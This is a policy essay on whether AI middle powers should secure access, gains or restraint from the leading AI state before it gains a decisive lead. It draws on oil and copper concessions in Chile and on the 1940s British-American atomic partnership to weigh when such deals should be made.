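# The closing-window argument: should middle powers secure AI agreements before one state gains a decisive lead?

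## What the closing-window argument says

The closing-window argument holds that countries allied with the leading AI power should reach agreements with it soon, because they can get the best terms while it still needs their help. Once it has pulled far enough ahead, the argument goes, their position will weaken, perhaps for good. Most people who make the argument have the United States in mind as the leading power, and countries such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as the allies. Most of their writing dates from 2025 and 2026.

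### The terms

In this debate, a *middle power* is a state with real economic or technical weight that hosts no leading AI developer. This is narrower than the term's older use in international relations, where scholars still disagree about its meaning. Anton Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* counts most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has written much of the literature on AI middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the wealth test. It includes countries that lack a frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or rules that give them some leverage over how companies deploy AI. This adds Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. France and Canada narrowly qualify too, because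 Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models with too little computing power to cross the paper's threshold. The definition matters for bargaining because a country can write influential rules without owning anything that an American developer would miss.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time, so a model that led the field last year may be cheap and ordinary today. *The leader* is the state whose developers are furthest ahead, which in nearly all of these sources means the United States.

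*Leverage* is what a state can give or withhold that the other side would find hard to do without. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. An *outside option* is what a party gets if no deal happens. One side's leverage depends on the other side's outside option. If American firms learned to make those machines themselves, the Dutch threat to withhold them would lose its force. The closing-window argument relies on this mechanism. The allies can lose leverage without growing weaker in absolute terms, because the leader gets better at managing without them.

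A *decisive lead*, also called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature, is an AI advantage large enough for its holder to get its way against all other states and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adopt a similar definition, in which the holder secures the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and can do so indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, anarchy means a world with no authority above the states.

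### Four premises and the objections to them

The argument needs four claims to be true.

1. The leader needs its allies now.
2. A decisive lead would end that need or sharply reduce it.
3. Such a lead may come soon.
4. A deal made now would still hold afterwards.

If premise 1 is false, the allies have nothing to bargain with, and if premises 2 and 3 are false, they have no reason to hurry. If premise 4 is false, they could negotiate good terms but lose the promised benefits just when they depend on them.

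The fullest case that the leading state needs allies is Tom Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will first build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or which of them would win the industrial expansion that followed. While the outcome is uncertain, the United States has reason to want its allies' chips, chipmaking equipment, and diplomatic and military support.

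People who believe the window has already closed deny this premise. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* calls these countries "already late" and points to five American companies whose capital spending should pass $700 billion in 2026. But that figure only measures who can afford to build AI, and a country that is far outspent on data centres can still make a part that every data centre needs. A more direct doubt is that an ally offering only to be a large customer isn't offering much. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing capacity, whereas an additional copy of a software package costs its seller almost nothing.

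Premise 2 has technical and economic critics. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive lead is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. Davidson's own post raises the economic doubt that AI creates value only in combination with factories, practical know-how, established suppliers and trusted brands, most of which lie outside the United States. An edited version of *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* adds that if AI first improves mainly through better software, allied control of chip supplies might matter little during that phase and more once it ends. Leverage could then dip and partly recover instead of being lost for good.

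Claims about how soon a decisive lead might come are largely forecasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as arguing that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves AI. Danny Buerkli, host of the podcast High Variance, summed up a conversation with Leicht by saying that the window to act was "low single-digit years rather than decades". In June 2026 Leicht told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes interviews and advice on AI risk, that allies had earlier seemed to have another year to arrange their first deals, but events were moving faster than expected.

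In the same interview, Leicht also gave a reason why a lead in models might turn into power slowly. Suppose American firms discover a new material a few months before European firms do. If any product made from it takes 24 months to leave the factory, the head start hardly matters. It begins to compound only when design, production and testing speed up too. Allies could therefore keep their leverage for years after American models move well ahead of the rest.

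One objection to premise 4 is that early deals would not bind a future hegemon. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States might reassure its adversaries, divide the problem into two parts. A penalty that deters the leader today may seem trivial compared with what it could gain after a decisive lead. The leader's intentions may also change, since new people take office and those already in office may want more once they can get it. Both points apply to promises made to allies, though allies start with more trust. Chatham House, the British think tank, raises a similar concern from the smaller state's perspective, describing alignment with a superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay both willing and able to give access.

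A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, since a deal need not last for ever if the imbalance might be temporary. Patell and Guest make this point about adversaries who expect to catch up eventually, and Davidson's edited post suggests a commitment of only two years, long enough to get allies through the most dangerous period.

### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Davidson's plan has two stages. In stage 1, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. Access to frontier models is central to this. To secure it, Davidson suggests they host data centres for American developers, use AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the sellers, buy large stakes in the leading companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson also suggests they build the factories, robots and energy supplies that advanced AI will need, and cultivate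 China as a credible alternative partner, even threatening to send chips and chipmaking equipment there. Davidson questions why allies should keep supplying Washington if it refused them access and Beijing offered it.

Stage 2 is a fallback in case the United States still appears headed for total dominance. Middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown, and then demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help crush them. Success at either stage would be enough, since middle powers would need to bind the leader only if they failed to stay strong, and binding it would protect them however far behind they fell. Davidson adds that the longer they wait to press for stage 2, the less leverage they will have, so they should start now with smaller demands, such as access to the documents that set out how AI systems in the American government should behave.

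The plan does not resolve a conflict between its two stages. Under Stage 1, allies would help the United States beat China, and every chip they deliver would bring the American lead closer. Supplying chips would earn them goodwill and access, but their influence depends on those chips being scarce. The threat to switch sides is meant to correct for this, and readers of the post disliked it. One feared that encouraging countries to play both sides during such a dangerous period would end in chaos. Another thought that middle powers would do better, for the world's sake and their own, to fight for a long ban on building such systems.

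Leicht shares Davidson's sense of urgency but wants something different. In July 2025, Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* described a global AI order still in flux, in which the United States and China might leave other countries little room once they had settled on a path. A year later, Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* suggested that a country with enough other leverage, such as military bases or key exports, could use it to compel a stable deal on access today. Leicht does not expect any such position to be permanent, but values it for the resources and choices it would give the country later. Leicht also puts no hope in treaties. Schwab and colleagues summarise the view as being that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. Leicht's closing-window argument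 therefore uses a very modest version of premise 4.

The most drastic form of the argument, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a coalition that would stop anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. As a state's research grew more dangerous, they would impose sanctions and eventually full economic isolation. The paper calls the alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Timing is critical because diplomatic and economic pressure might suffice early on, but a superpower that believed total victory was within reach might accept even complete isolation as a temporary hardship.

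### Access, gains and restraint

These writers disagree partly because they want different things from the leader. An ally might seek access to frontier models, a share of the gains from them, or limits on the leader's conduct or on AI development itself. Each goal depends on a different source of leverage, so the best time to bargain may differ among the three.

The case for an early deal is strongest for access to frontier models. American developers are short of computing capacity now, and Leicht's preferred bargain, compute-for-access, exploits that shortage. A country hosts data centres in return for guaranteed use of frontier models, ideally with access parity, meaning the same models on the same terms and at the same time as users in the American market. Leicht estimates that a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that can offer a gigawatt within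 one to two years has something valuable to trade. The offer loses value if the shortage eases. A deal also becomes harder to reach if Washington, which has begun to intervene in who may use the strongest models, turns that into a settled system of control.

A middle power's share in the gains from AI depends on having things that AI makes more valuable, such as precision manufacturing, production data and skilled technicians. Waiting to sell these assets can be worthwhile. Leicht warns middle powers against letting foreign investors buy up their industrial firms now, because the owners do not yet understand what those firms will be worth and would accept a price that looks generous only by today's standards. But middle powers cannot delay preparing these assets for AI. An American company has a reason to work with the owner of a factory that an AI system can monitor and adjust, but if the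 factory is outdated, the company has a reason to build a replacement at home. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) emphasizes this kind of preparation, focusing on how well middle powers adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies, which has no single deadline.

The closing-window argument applies most closely to restraint, which is also the hardest commitment to obtain. A leader gives up little by renouncing a power that it does not yet have and may never get, but it gives up a great deal once it has that power. Limits on development, however, would already require a large sacrifice from the United States. Leicht regards the lead in frontier AI as the country's main advantage over China, so even a slowdown that applied equally to both would hurt the United States more. An ally that asks for a pause is therefore asking for far more than one that asks for a guarantee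 against attack, and it should expect to offer more in return.

### Why falling leverage does not settle the date

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true and allied leverage is falling, today may not be the best day to deal. What an ally obtains depends on how much leverage exists (*L*), how much of it the ally can use (*u*), and whether it asks for the right things (*q*). If the worth of a deal is the product *L* × *u* × *q*, waiting a year is better only if *u* × *q* rises by a larger factor than *L* falls. For instance, if leverage halves, *u* × *q* has to more than double.

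In an invented example, leverage starts at 100 and loses a fifth of its value each year, falling to 80 and then 64. The usable share rises from 30 per cent to 50 and then 55 as governments take notice and coordinate, and *q* stays fixed at 1. The deal is then worth 30 today, 40 in a year and about 35 in two years, so the best time to sign is a year away even though leverage falls throughout. If leverage halves each year instead, the values are 30, 25 and about 14, and the ally should sign at once. Falling leverage is therefore not enough to justify signing now, and the argument also needs a claim about how fast it falls.

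The usable share still appears to be low. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, argues that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI progress, and a government that does not believe a decisive lead is possible will not do much to guard against one. Middle powers also lack unity. Leicht expects the UK, South Korea and Japan to prefer their own ties with Washington to a common front for as long as those ties seem to work. Even the agreement proposed in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* would not take effect until its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so that early joiners do not provoke a superpower before they are strong enough to resist it.

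Countries have learned more about what to ask for with experience. Leicht notes that the talks over Stargate Norway, a data centre project that originally involved OpenAI, came before countries felt an acute need for guaranteed access to frontier models, and that no existing deal framework yet includes such a guarantee. A country that had rushed to sign in 2025 might have used its leverage to get the wrong thing. Countries know less about how to secure restraint. Davidson concedes that nobody could easily verify whether an AI system would keep refusing to coerce other countries after its owners had tried to retrain or replace it.

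Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, treats such uncertainty as a reason to delay. Drawing on South Korea, Singapore and India, Tran argues that countries between the two great powers gain from keeping their commitments open. Choosing early can lock a country into one side's technology, leave its regulations incompatible with other markets and tie it to the wrong partner, and some of that damage may be permanent. A country that both sides still court can also act as a certifier or go-between when neither side believes the other's account of its own AI.

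Delay remains risky despite Tran's case for it. Awareness rises in Washington too, and Leicht expects American retaliation to become harder to avoid as officials there understand what is at stake. Allied governments tend to be at least some months behind what the situation requires. In *The Delhi Gap*, Leicht expects accidents and economic shocks to lag so far behind model capabilities that governments waiting for them would act much too late. Signing too late is also worse than signing too early, because an ally that signs a year early gets poorer terms than it might have had, while one that signs a year after a decisive lead may get no agreement at all.

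An ally can ease the dilemma by negotiating in two stages. It can sign an agreement for access now, with terms that reopen for each new generation of models, and hold back its strongest leverage, such as control over chipmaking equipment, until it has partners and knows what limits to demand. This works only if the leader does not require the ally to give up that leverage in exchange for access, and if the leverage is still effective when the ally uses it.

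## Oil and mining concessions and the obsolescing bargain

An *obsolescing bargain* is a deal that one side reopens because the other side lost bargaining power once it had invested. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern, with mines and oilfields in mind, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host governments. A middle power faces the same problem when it has to hand over something valuable now in return for promises about the future.

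### How the bargain changes

Before a foreign company invests in a mine in a poor country, it can walk away. It has money and skills that the country lacks, other countries also have ore, and nobody yet knows whether the deposit will be profitable. The government therefore has to offer generous terms, such as low taxes.

Once the company has built the mine, it can't move the shaft and smelter elsewhere, so most of its money is *sunk*, meaning that it would lose the money by leaving. The uncertainty is also gone, and if the mine turns out to be rich, terms that fairly rewarded the company's risk start to look too generous. Meanwhile, local engineers and managers learn the business, and the government needs the company less each year. Eventually the government asks for higher taxes, a share of the ownership or the whole mine. Vernon summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me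 lately?", according to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his books.

Once a mine is built, the government can tax it more heavily without driving the company away. Suppose a mine costs $100 million to build, will earn $150 million after running costs, and would fetch $10 million as scrap. Before construction, the company will refuse any total tax above $50 million. Afterwards, it does better by staying than by scrapping the mine as long as the tax is below $140 million. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) point out in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that both sides can still gain from the mine. Their shares of the gain depend on who could more easily do without the other.

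A company that sees this coming will ask for more at the start. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, a study of how Chile nationalised its copper mines, gives a simple formula. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> be the return the company can earn in a safe country, *p* the chance that the host seizes the investment, and *β* the fraction of its value that the host would pay back. The return the company needs from the risky country is then

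*r*<sub>D</sub> = (*r*<sub>A</sub> + *p*(1 − *β*)) / (1 − *p*(1 − *β*)).

If a safe investment returns 11.6 per cent, a company facing a one-in-ten chance of seizure, with half the value repaid if that happens, needs a return of about 17.5 per cent. (Edwards prints 22 per cent for this example, but the formula doesn't give that figure.) So some of what looks like excess profit is payment for the risk of seizure, and a government with a reputation for reopening deals will get worse terms in the first contract.

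### Copper in Chile

American companies built large copper mines in Chile after 1910. By 1918 Chileans owned only 4.47 per cent of the country's copper output, down from 90 per cent earlier, according to *The American Copper Companies and the Chilean Government, 1920-1967* (Mamalakis, 1967). Anaconda and Kennecott owned the big mines, which paid only token taxes until 1939.

The terms changed when the state ran short of money. Exports of nitrate, the state's main source of revenue, had collapsed in the 1930s. The government that took office at the end of 1938 had close ties to landowners and little wish to tax farming, so it taxed copper instead. A reference article from EBSCO gives the base rate as 33 per cent in the early 1940s. By 1955, income taxes, fixed selling prices and unfavourable exchange rates together took 85 per cent of the companies' operating income, according to TIME's 1955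 news report *CHILE*.

Chile's power was limited because the companies, though unable to remove their mines, could decline to expand them. The value of their output fell by almost half between 1948 and 1953, and by 1952 Chile's share of world copper production was down to 13 per cent, from 44 per cent in the 1860s. In 1955 the government backed down and introduced a tax of 75 per cent that fell to 50 per cent for a company that doubled its output. Production rose steadily afterwards. Vernon's model explains what happens to investment already made, but when the host wants new investment, the company can walk away again.

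In the 1960s the argument moved from taxes to ownership. Copper rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the Chilean left complained that foreigners were sharing a windfall that full nationalisation would have kept in Chile. In 1967 Kennecott sold the state 51 per cent of its mine, El Teniente. Kennecott kept control of management and sales, and lent the new joint company $80 million to expand. Anaconda refused to sell at first, but in 1969 it gave up 51 per cent of its two main mines. That year Chile also secured 91 per cent of whatever copper earned above 60 cents a pound.

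These terms lasted less than five years. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidency in 1970, and in July 1971 Congress amended the constitution to nationalise the large mines. Conservatives joined the unanimous vote, so Allende's politics can't be the whole explanation. Compensation for each mine was to equal its book value (roughly, what the owners had spent on it, less wear) minus all profits since 1955 above 12 per cent of book value a year. This formula gave a negative figure for the three biggest mines. By its calculation, Kennecott owed Chile $310.4 million for El Teniente. The company protested that its alleged "excess" profits from the mine exceeded its total income from it over the same years. Edwards calculates that fairly small corrections would have left Chile owing something for all three mines.

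In 1974, after a military coup had removed Allende, the new government settled. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it had claimed, and Kennecott $68 million of $276 million. Anaconda recovered a larger share of its claim, which complicates a well-known lesson from the case. The political scientist Theodore Moran wrote the standard account, *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975). Eden and colleagues cite his research for the claim that Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation while Anaconda, which had not, got none. Kennecott may still have done better than the settlement suggests, because American government insurance covered about $85 million of what Chile owed it for the 1967 sale. But the case is weaker evidence for the value of alliances than it once seemed.

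The cycle then began again. According to Nazer Ahumada's *Nacionalizacion y Privatizacion del Cobre Chileno 1971-2002*, about thirty years after nationalisation foreign companies produced 65.5 per cent of Chile's copper and paid very little tax. In 2024 a new royalty raised the tax burden on large mines from 39 to 44.3 per cent, the consultancy Plusmining estimates. Guajardo's *What the royalty reform left behind* notes that most current projects extend existing mines, so their owners have little room to postpone them.

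### Companies that kept their power

Vernon's model does much worse outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It measured bargaining outcomes by the share of each subsidiary that the American parent still owned, since host governments often pressed for local ownership.

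Relative bargaining power helped explain who owned the factories, but manufacturers did not steadily lose it as mining companies had. Host governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the local factory was largely separate from the parent's worldwide production. Where technology kept changing, the company's power declined very slowly and could even grow. A government that took over such a factory would be left with an outdated product and nobody to supply the next one. The companies also kept most of their research at home. In 1982 American parent companies spent about $37.6 billion on research and development in the United States, against $260 million by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries.

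This result calls for caution because a comparison across countries can't follow a single bargain through time, and ownership is a crude measure of success. As Kobrin observes, a 60 per cent stake means something different to a company that wanted 100 per cent than to one that wanted 66. But according to Eden and colleagues, Vachani reached a similar conclusion in a study that did look across time. Among American, British and other European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, those with more advanced technology were better at holding on to their terms over repeated negotiations.

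Even in oil, companies regained bargaining power when the work became harder. Kobrin gives the example of deep-water drilling, which host governments could not easily do themselves. Foreign oil companies had other leverage over Canada in the 1980s, and defeated its National Energy Program by enlisting Washington's help, moving their rigs abroad and cancelling new projects.

Mexico's car industry reversed Vernon's sequence. The government had the most bargaining power before the foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted to sell to Mexican customers. Once they had suppliers and dealers across the country, they became harder to pressure, and Mexico still wanted the technology they promised to bring next.

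In *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'*, Ramamurti (2001) later argued that home and host governments now begin by agreeing on general investment rules, directly or through international bodies, and individual companies then negotiate within them. The abstract of *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* goes further, arguing that investment agreements now protect companies so well that governments must get the first contract right. Vernon doubted this and, in Eden's account, regarded such treaties as fragile and easy to breach.

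Eden and colleagues kept the basic elements of Vernon's theory (each side's goals, resources and constraints) but dropped the assumption that power always moves towards the host. In their version, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and an obsolescing bargain is one rare outcome among several. This makes the theory more accurate, but it can't be used to predict which way power will move. Kobrin's result is more helpful for that, because it suggests asking whether each side still needs what the other will deliver next.

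### Which side's bargain obsolesces in AI

In a deal over AI, a middle power can end up in Chile's position or in Anaconda's, depending on what it supplies.

A country that hosts a data centre is in Chile's position. Before construction, the developer can choose among several countries. Afterwards, its building, grid connection and chips are all in one country, whose government controls its permits, taxes and electricity. That government can then ask for more than it got at the start. If it agreed to host without a guarantee of access to frontier models, it may be able to demand one once the data centre is running. This part of allied leverage should therefore rise after the deal, contrary to the closing-window argument's premise that allied leverage declines over time.

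An ally that hands over its factories or know-how is in Anaconda's position. If one of its chipmakers moves production to the United States, the new plant is under American law, American engineers learn to run it, and the ally's government can no longer easily threaten to withhold the plant's output. It also can't withhold chips that have already shipped. Washington might still honour the original terms, but would have less reason to.

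The leader, meanwhile, resembles Kobrin's high-technology manufacturers. An ally that secured a complete copy of this year's best model would want the next one within a year or so, and the research behind that one would still be in the leader's laboratories. The leader's power should last as long as its models keep improving in ways that its allies care about. If progress slowed, or if models that anyone can download became good enough for most purposes, AI would look more like a mature industry and the advantage would shift towards the hosts.

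Allies can benefit from the same effect. The Dutch government has little leverage over a customer through a machine ASML has already delivered, but the customer will also want spare parts, servicing and the next generation of machines. An ally can therefore hand over a lot and still have leverage, as long as it keeps improving what it sells and the leader can't learn to make it.

When a country hosts a data centre in exchange for model access, its power over the existing building grows, but it still needs new models. Over several rounds of bargaining, the leader probably has the better position, because the host's main asset ages while the leader keeps renewing its own. The host does better if the developer needs to expand, because a government that can refuse land and power for the next data centre has the same kind of leverage that the copper companies had over Chile in the early 1950s,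 when they could refuse to dig.

The Mexican case also casts doubt on Davidson's suggestion that allies should use American AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. A cutoff would hurt the sellers, but it would probably do more harm to an economy that had rebuilt its offices and factories around one company's models, and the company would know that. A country that mainly has its customers to offer should therefore bargain hard before they come to depend on the product.

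### Where the comparison breaks down

Chile still had its copper after the Americans left, but a government that seized a data centre could lose access to the developer's models, because the developer could stop supplying them from abroad. Chileans had also learned copper mining by working in the mines, whereas running a data centre teaches people about cooling and electricity but little about training a frontier model. The government could still rent out the chips or run freely available models on them, so threatening seizure would give it some leverage, even though seizure wouldn't give it the frontier AI it most wants.

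Chips also lose their value within a few years, whereas Edwards values the Chilean mines on the assumption that they would last another thirty. Suppose a data centre contains $6 billion of chips and $4 billion of buildings and power equipment, and the chips lose a quarter of their original value each year. The developer has $10 billion at stake on opening day, $7 billion after two years and $4 billion after four, even if the buildings and power equipment lose nothing. It can restore the value by installing new chips, but each time it could put them in another country instead. A host that wants to reopen the terms should therefore do so fairly soon after the centre opens.

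Mines and AI models also differ in law. Chile could appeal to a 1962 United Nations declaration that countries own their natural resources, and the United States never disputed Chile's right to nationalise the mines, only the compensation. A host country has authority over the buildings and machines on its soil, but no comparable claim to a foreign company's AI model.

The largest difference is that middle powers are states, not firms. A mining company could buy insurance against seizure and ask its own government for help. A middle power can't insure its leverage, but it can respond to bad treatment in other areas, such as trade or military bases. The leading state can do the same on a larger scale, so a host country that presses an American developer too hard may find itself negotiating with the US government.

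Anaconda and Kennecott eventually recovered some of their money because Chile's new rulers wanted good commercial relations with the United States. A middle power would have no similar way to get redress from a state that had gained a decisive lead and no longer needed anything from it.

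## Britain's atomic partnership with the United States, 1940–1958

The nearest historical match for the closing-window argument is Britain's atomic partnership with the United States, in which a smaller ally bargained over the technology that would give the larger one its lead. Britain was ahead in 1940 and 1941 but had fallen well behind by the end of 1942. In August 1943 it secured a place in the American project and a veto over the use of the bomb. The United States cut off most of the exchange in 1946 and ended the veto in 1948. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

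### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, rather than the tons physicists had assumed. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, took up the idea and reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though very costly.

Churchill was reluctant to share scientific secrets with the Americans without "something very definite in return", according to *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022), a history of the British contribution to the bomb. But Britain badly needed American help after the fall of France. In September 1940 the scientific adviser Henry Tizard went to Washington with instructions to tell the Americans everything Britain was doing in military science, and he set no conditions. A member of the MAUD committee went with him and described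 the committee's work.

The Americans made little use of the British MAUD papers at first. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over in August 1941, he found that the head of the American uranium committee had locked them in a safe. Oliphant then briefed leading American physicists without official authority. In October Vannevar Bush, who directed the American government's wartime research, took the MAUD findings to President Roosevelt and won approval for a larger and faster project.

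British knowledge therefore helped start the effort that soon left Britain behind. Davidson's plan for middle powers carries the same risk. Britain had good reasons to share its knowledge anyway. It feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and it couldn't spare the factories to build one itself.

On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries' efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied coolly two months later. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the secret, although a Soviet spy had already passed the MAUD report to Moscow from London. They also worried that the United States might withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union without a bomb. Lee counts the delay among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with Washington.

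### The Americans pull ahead

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the United States into the war, and the American atomic project suddenly had far more money. British scientists who visited in early 1942 could see the balance shifting toward the Americans. In June Churchill proposed to Roosevelt that they pool their information and work as equals, which was roughly what Roosevelt had offered eight months before. Churchill left believing that cooperation would continue, but Roosevelt's scientific and military officials spent the rest of the year working against it.

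Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill in a minute of 30 July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly, we shall be outstripped". Britain still had a real contribution to bring to a merger, he wrote, but "soon we shall have little or none". Margaret Gowing, the British project's official historian, printed the minute in *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964). Anderson was making the closing-window argument, and he was right that Britain had little time. Within five months, American officials had worked out that they would lose little by shutting Britain out.

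In a letter of 14 December, James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy on the project, argued for sharing less with Britain. He thought that allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war (Wellerstein, 2012, *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*). Britain was not making the explosive material, so he reasoned that telling it how would not help it fight. Britain had left large-scale production to the Americans partly to avoid wasting resources, and Conant now treated that choice as a reason to withhold information.

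Bush sent the president's senior advisers a fuller assessment the next day. The National Security Archive, an American research library, has published this *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), in which Bush went through Britain's sources of leverage one at a time:

- **Uranium separation.** The British had a promising method of their own, called diffusion. Losing access to it would "hinder somewhat but not seriously embarrass" the American effort.
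- **Scientists.** A British-backed team that was moving to Canada included perhaps the world's best expert on reactors that use heavy water, a rare form of water. Its withdrawal would hurt, though not fatally.
- **Heavy water.** Canada might refuse to deliver the half ton a month due from a new plant there. But American plants were expected to produce at least four times as much by January 1944, so a refusal would only slow the work.
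- **Uranium ore.** Canada had the best supply, and Bush would not guess whether the United States could manage without it in the long run. Enough ore for the wartime programme, however, was already in hand or on its way.

Bush recommended sharing only what the recipient could use during the war, and Roosevelt agreed. Britain and the United States would exchange information freely on diffusion, share only basic science on heavy water and plutonium (another explosive material), and share nothing on the design of the bomb.

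In early 1943 the British retaliated by holding back scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In a telegram of 16 February, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, that the Americans were asking for British results "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". He wrote again on 27 February and 20 March, and the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* from that spring records that in mid-April Hopkins was still promising an answer.

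Britain had a poor alternative to working with the United States. Its officials estimated that a separation plant alone might cost £50 million to build, and that a full British programme would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. It would disrupt other war work and probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. They advised the government to approach the Americans again before pursuing its own programme.

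### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Britain still had some leverage. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided that a few British scientists, especially James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, could speed up the work. But the breakthrough came from Churchill's personal appeals. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Churchill told Bush that unless the two countries worked together, Germany or Russia might get the bomb first and use it for blackmail.

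Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. It had five main terms:

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent.
4. The American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war.
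5. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the joint work.

Lee describes the deal as given in return for Churchill's agreement that an American would command the Normandy landings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Roosevelt had ordered his officials to renew the exchange a month earlier. Still, the atomic talks were part of a much wider alliance, to which Britain had more to offer than it had left to offer in atomic research.

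The agreement provided for full exchange of scientific research between people working on the same part of the project, but left exchange about the design and operation of large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". General Leslie Groves ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project. Robert Norris, one of his biographers, points out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the "ad hoc" wording allowed Groves to withhold information. Groves kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, the site that made plutonium, and Chadwick visited it only once.

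Another weakness was that the agreement's stated purpose was to finish the bomb during the war. Its only specific terms for post-war industry, in the fourth clause, favoured the United States. Churchill tried to fill the gap in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, where the two leaders signed a short note, or aide-mémoire. It was published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), after the British code name for the project. Under its terms, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could not end the partnership without Britain's consent.

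Britain used its right to consent to the use of the bomb once. In April 1945 its military representative in Washington told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reports that Churchill and Anderson briefly discussed the proper form of consent, and that Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July. The Americans had respected the consent clause, but since Britain didn't object to the bombing, nobody learned whether they would have accepted a refusal.

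### How the promises failed

Hardly anyone knew what Roosevelt and Churchill had promised. Bush complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that Roosevelt had discussed atomic relations with the British without first consulting the people responsible for the project, and had done almost the same at the time of Quebec. In March 1944 Churchill rejected Anderson's suggestion that more ministers should know about the work, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

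When the British cited the Hyde Park note in June 1945, the Americans couldn't find their copy. Someone had filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking "tube alloys" referred to naval guns or boiler tubes. Roosevelt had died that April, and British voters removed Churchill from office in July, so neither man who had made the promises was in power when the war ended.

In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, tried to renew the partnership by signing a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". But a longer paper by Groves and Anderson limited full cooperation to basic science and proposed replacing British consent to the use of the bomb with consultation. According to U.S. State Department files, the American war secretary explained that there had been too little time to draft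 a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by an American official, Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. Britain wanted help with reactors that would make plutonium. The Americans did not want such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also objected that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, which could disturb the ongoing talks on international control of atomic energy. The two governments had kept the original deal secret, so they could not easily replace it with a public one.

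In the spring of 1946 Truman told Attlee that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to include designs for atomic plants. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the joint project and was entitled to help in restarting that work. He also complained that the Americans were much happier to cooperate on uranium ore, which benefited them, than on information, which would benefit Britain.

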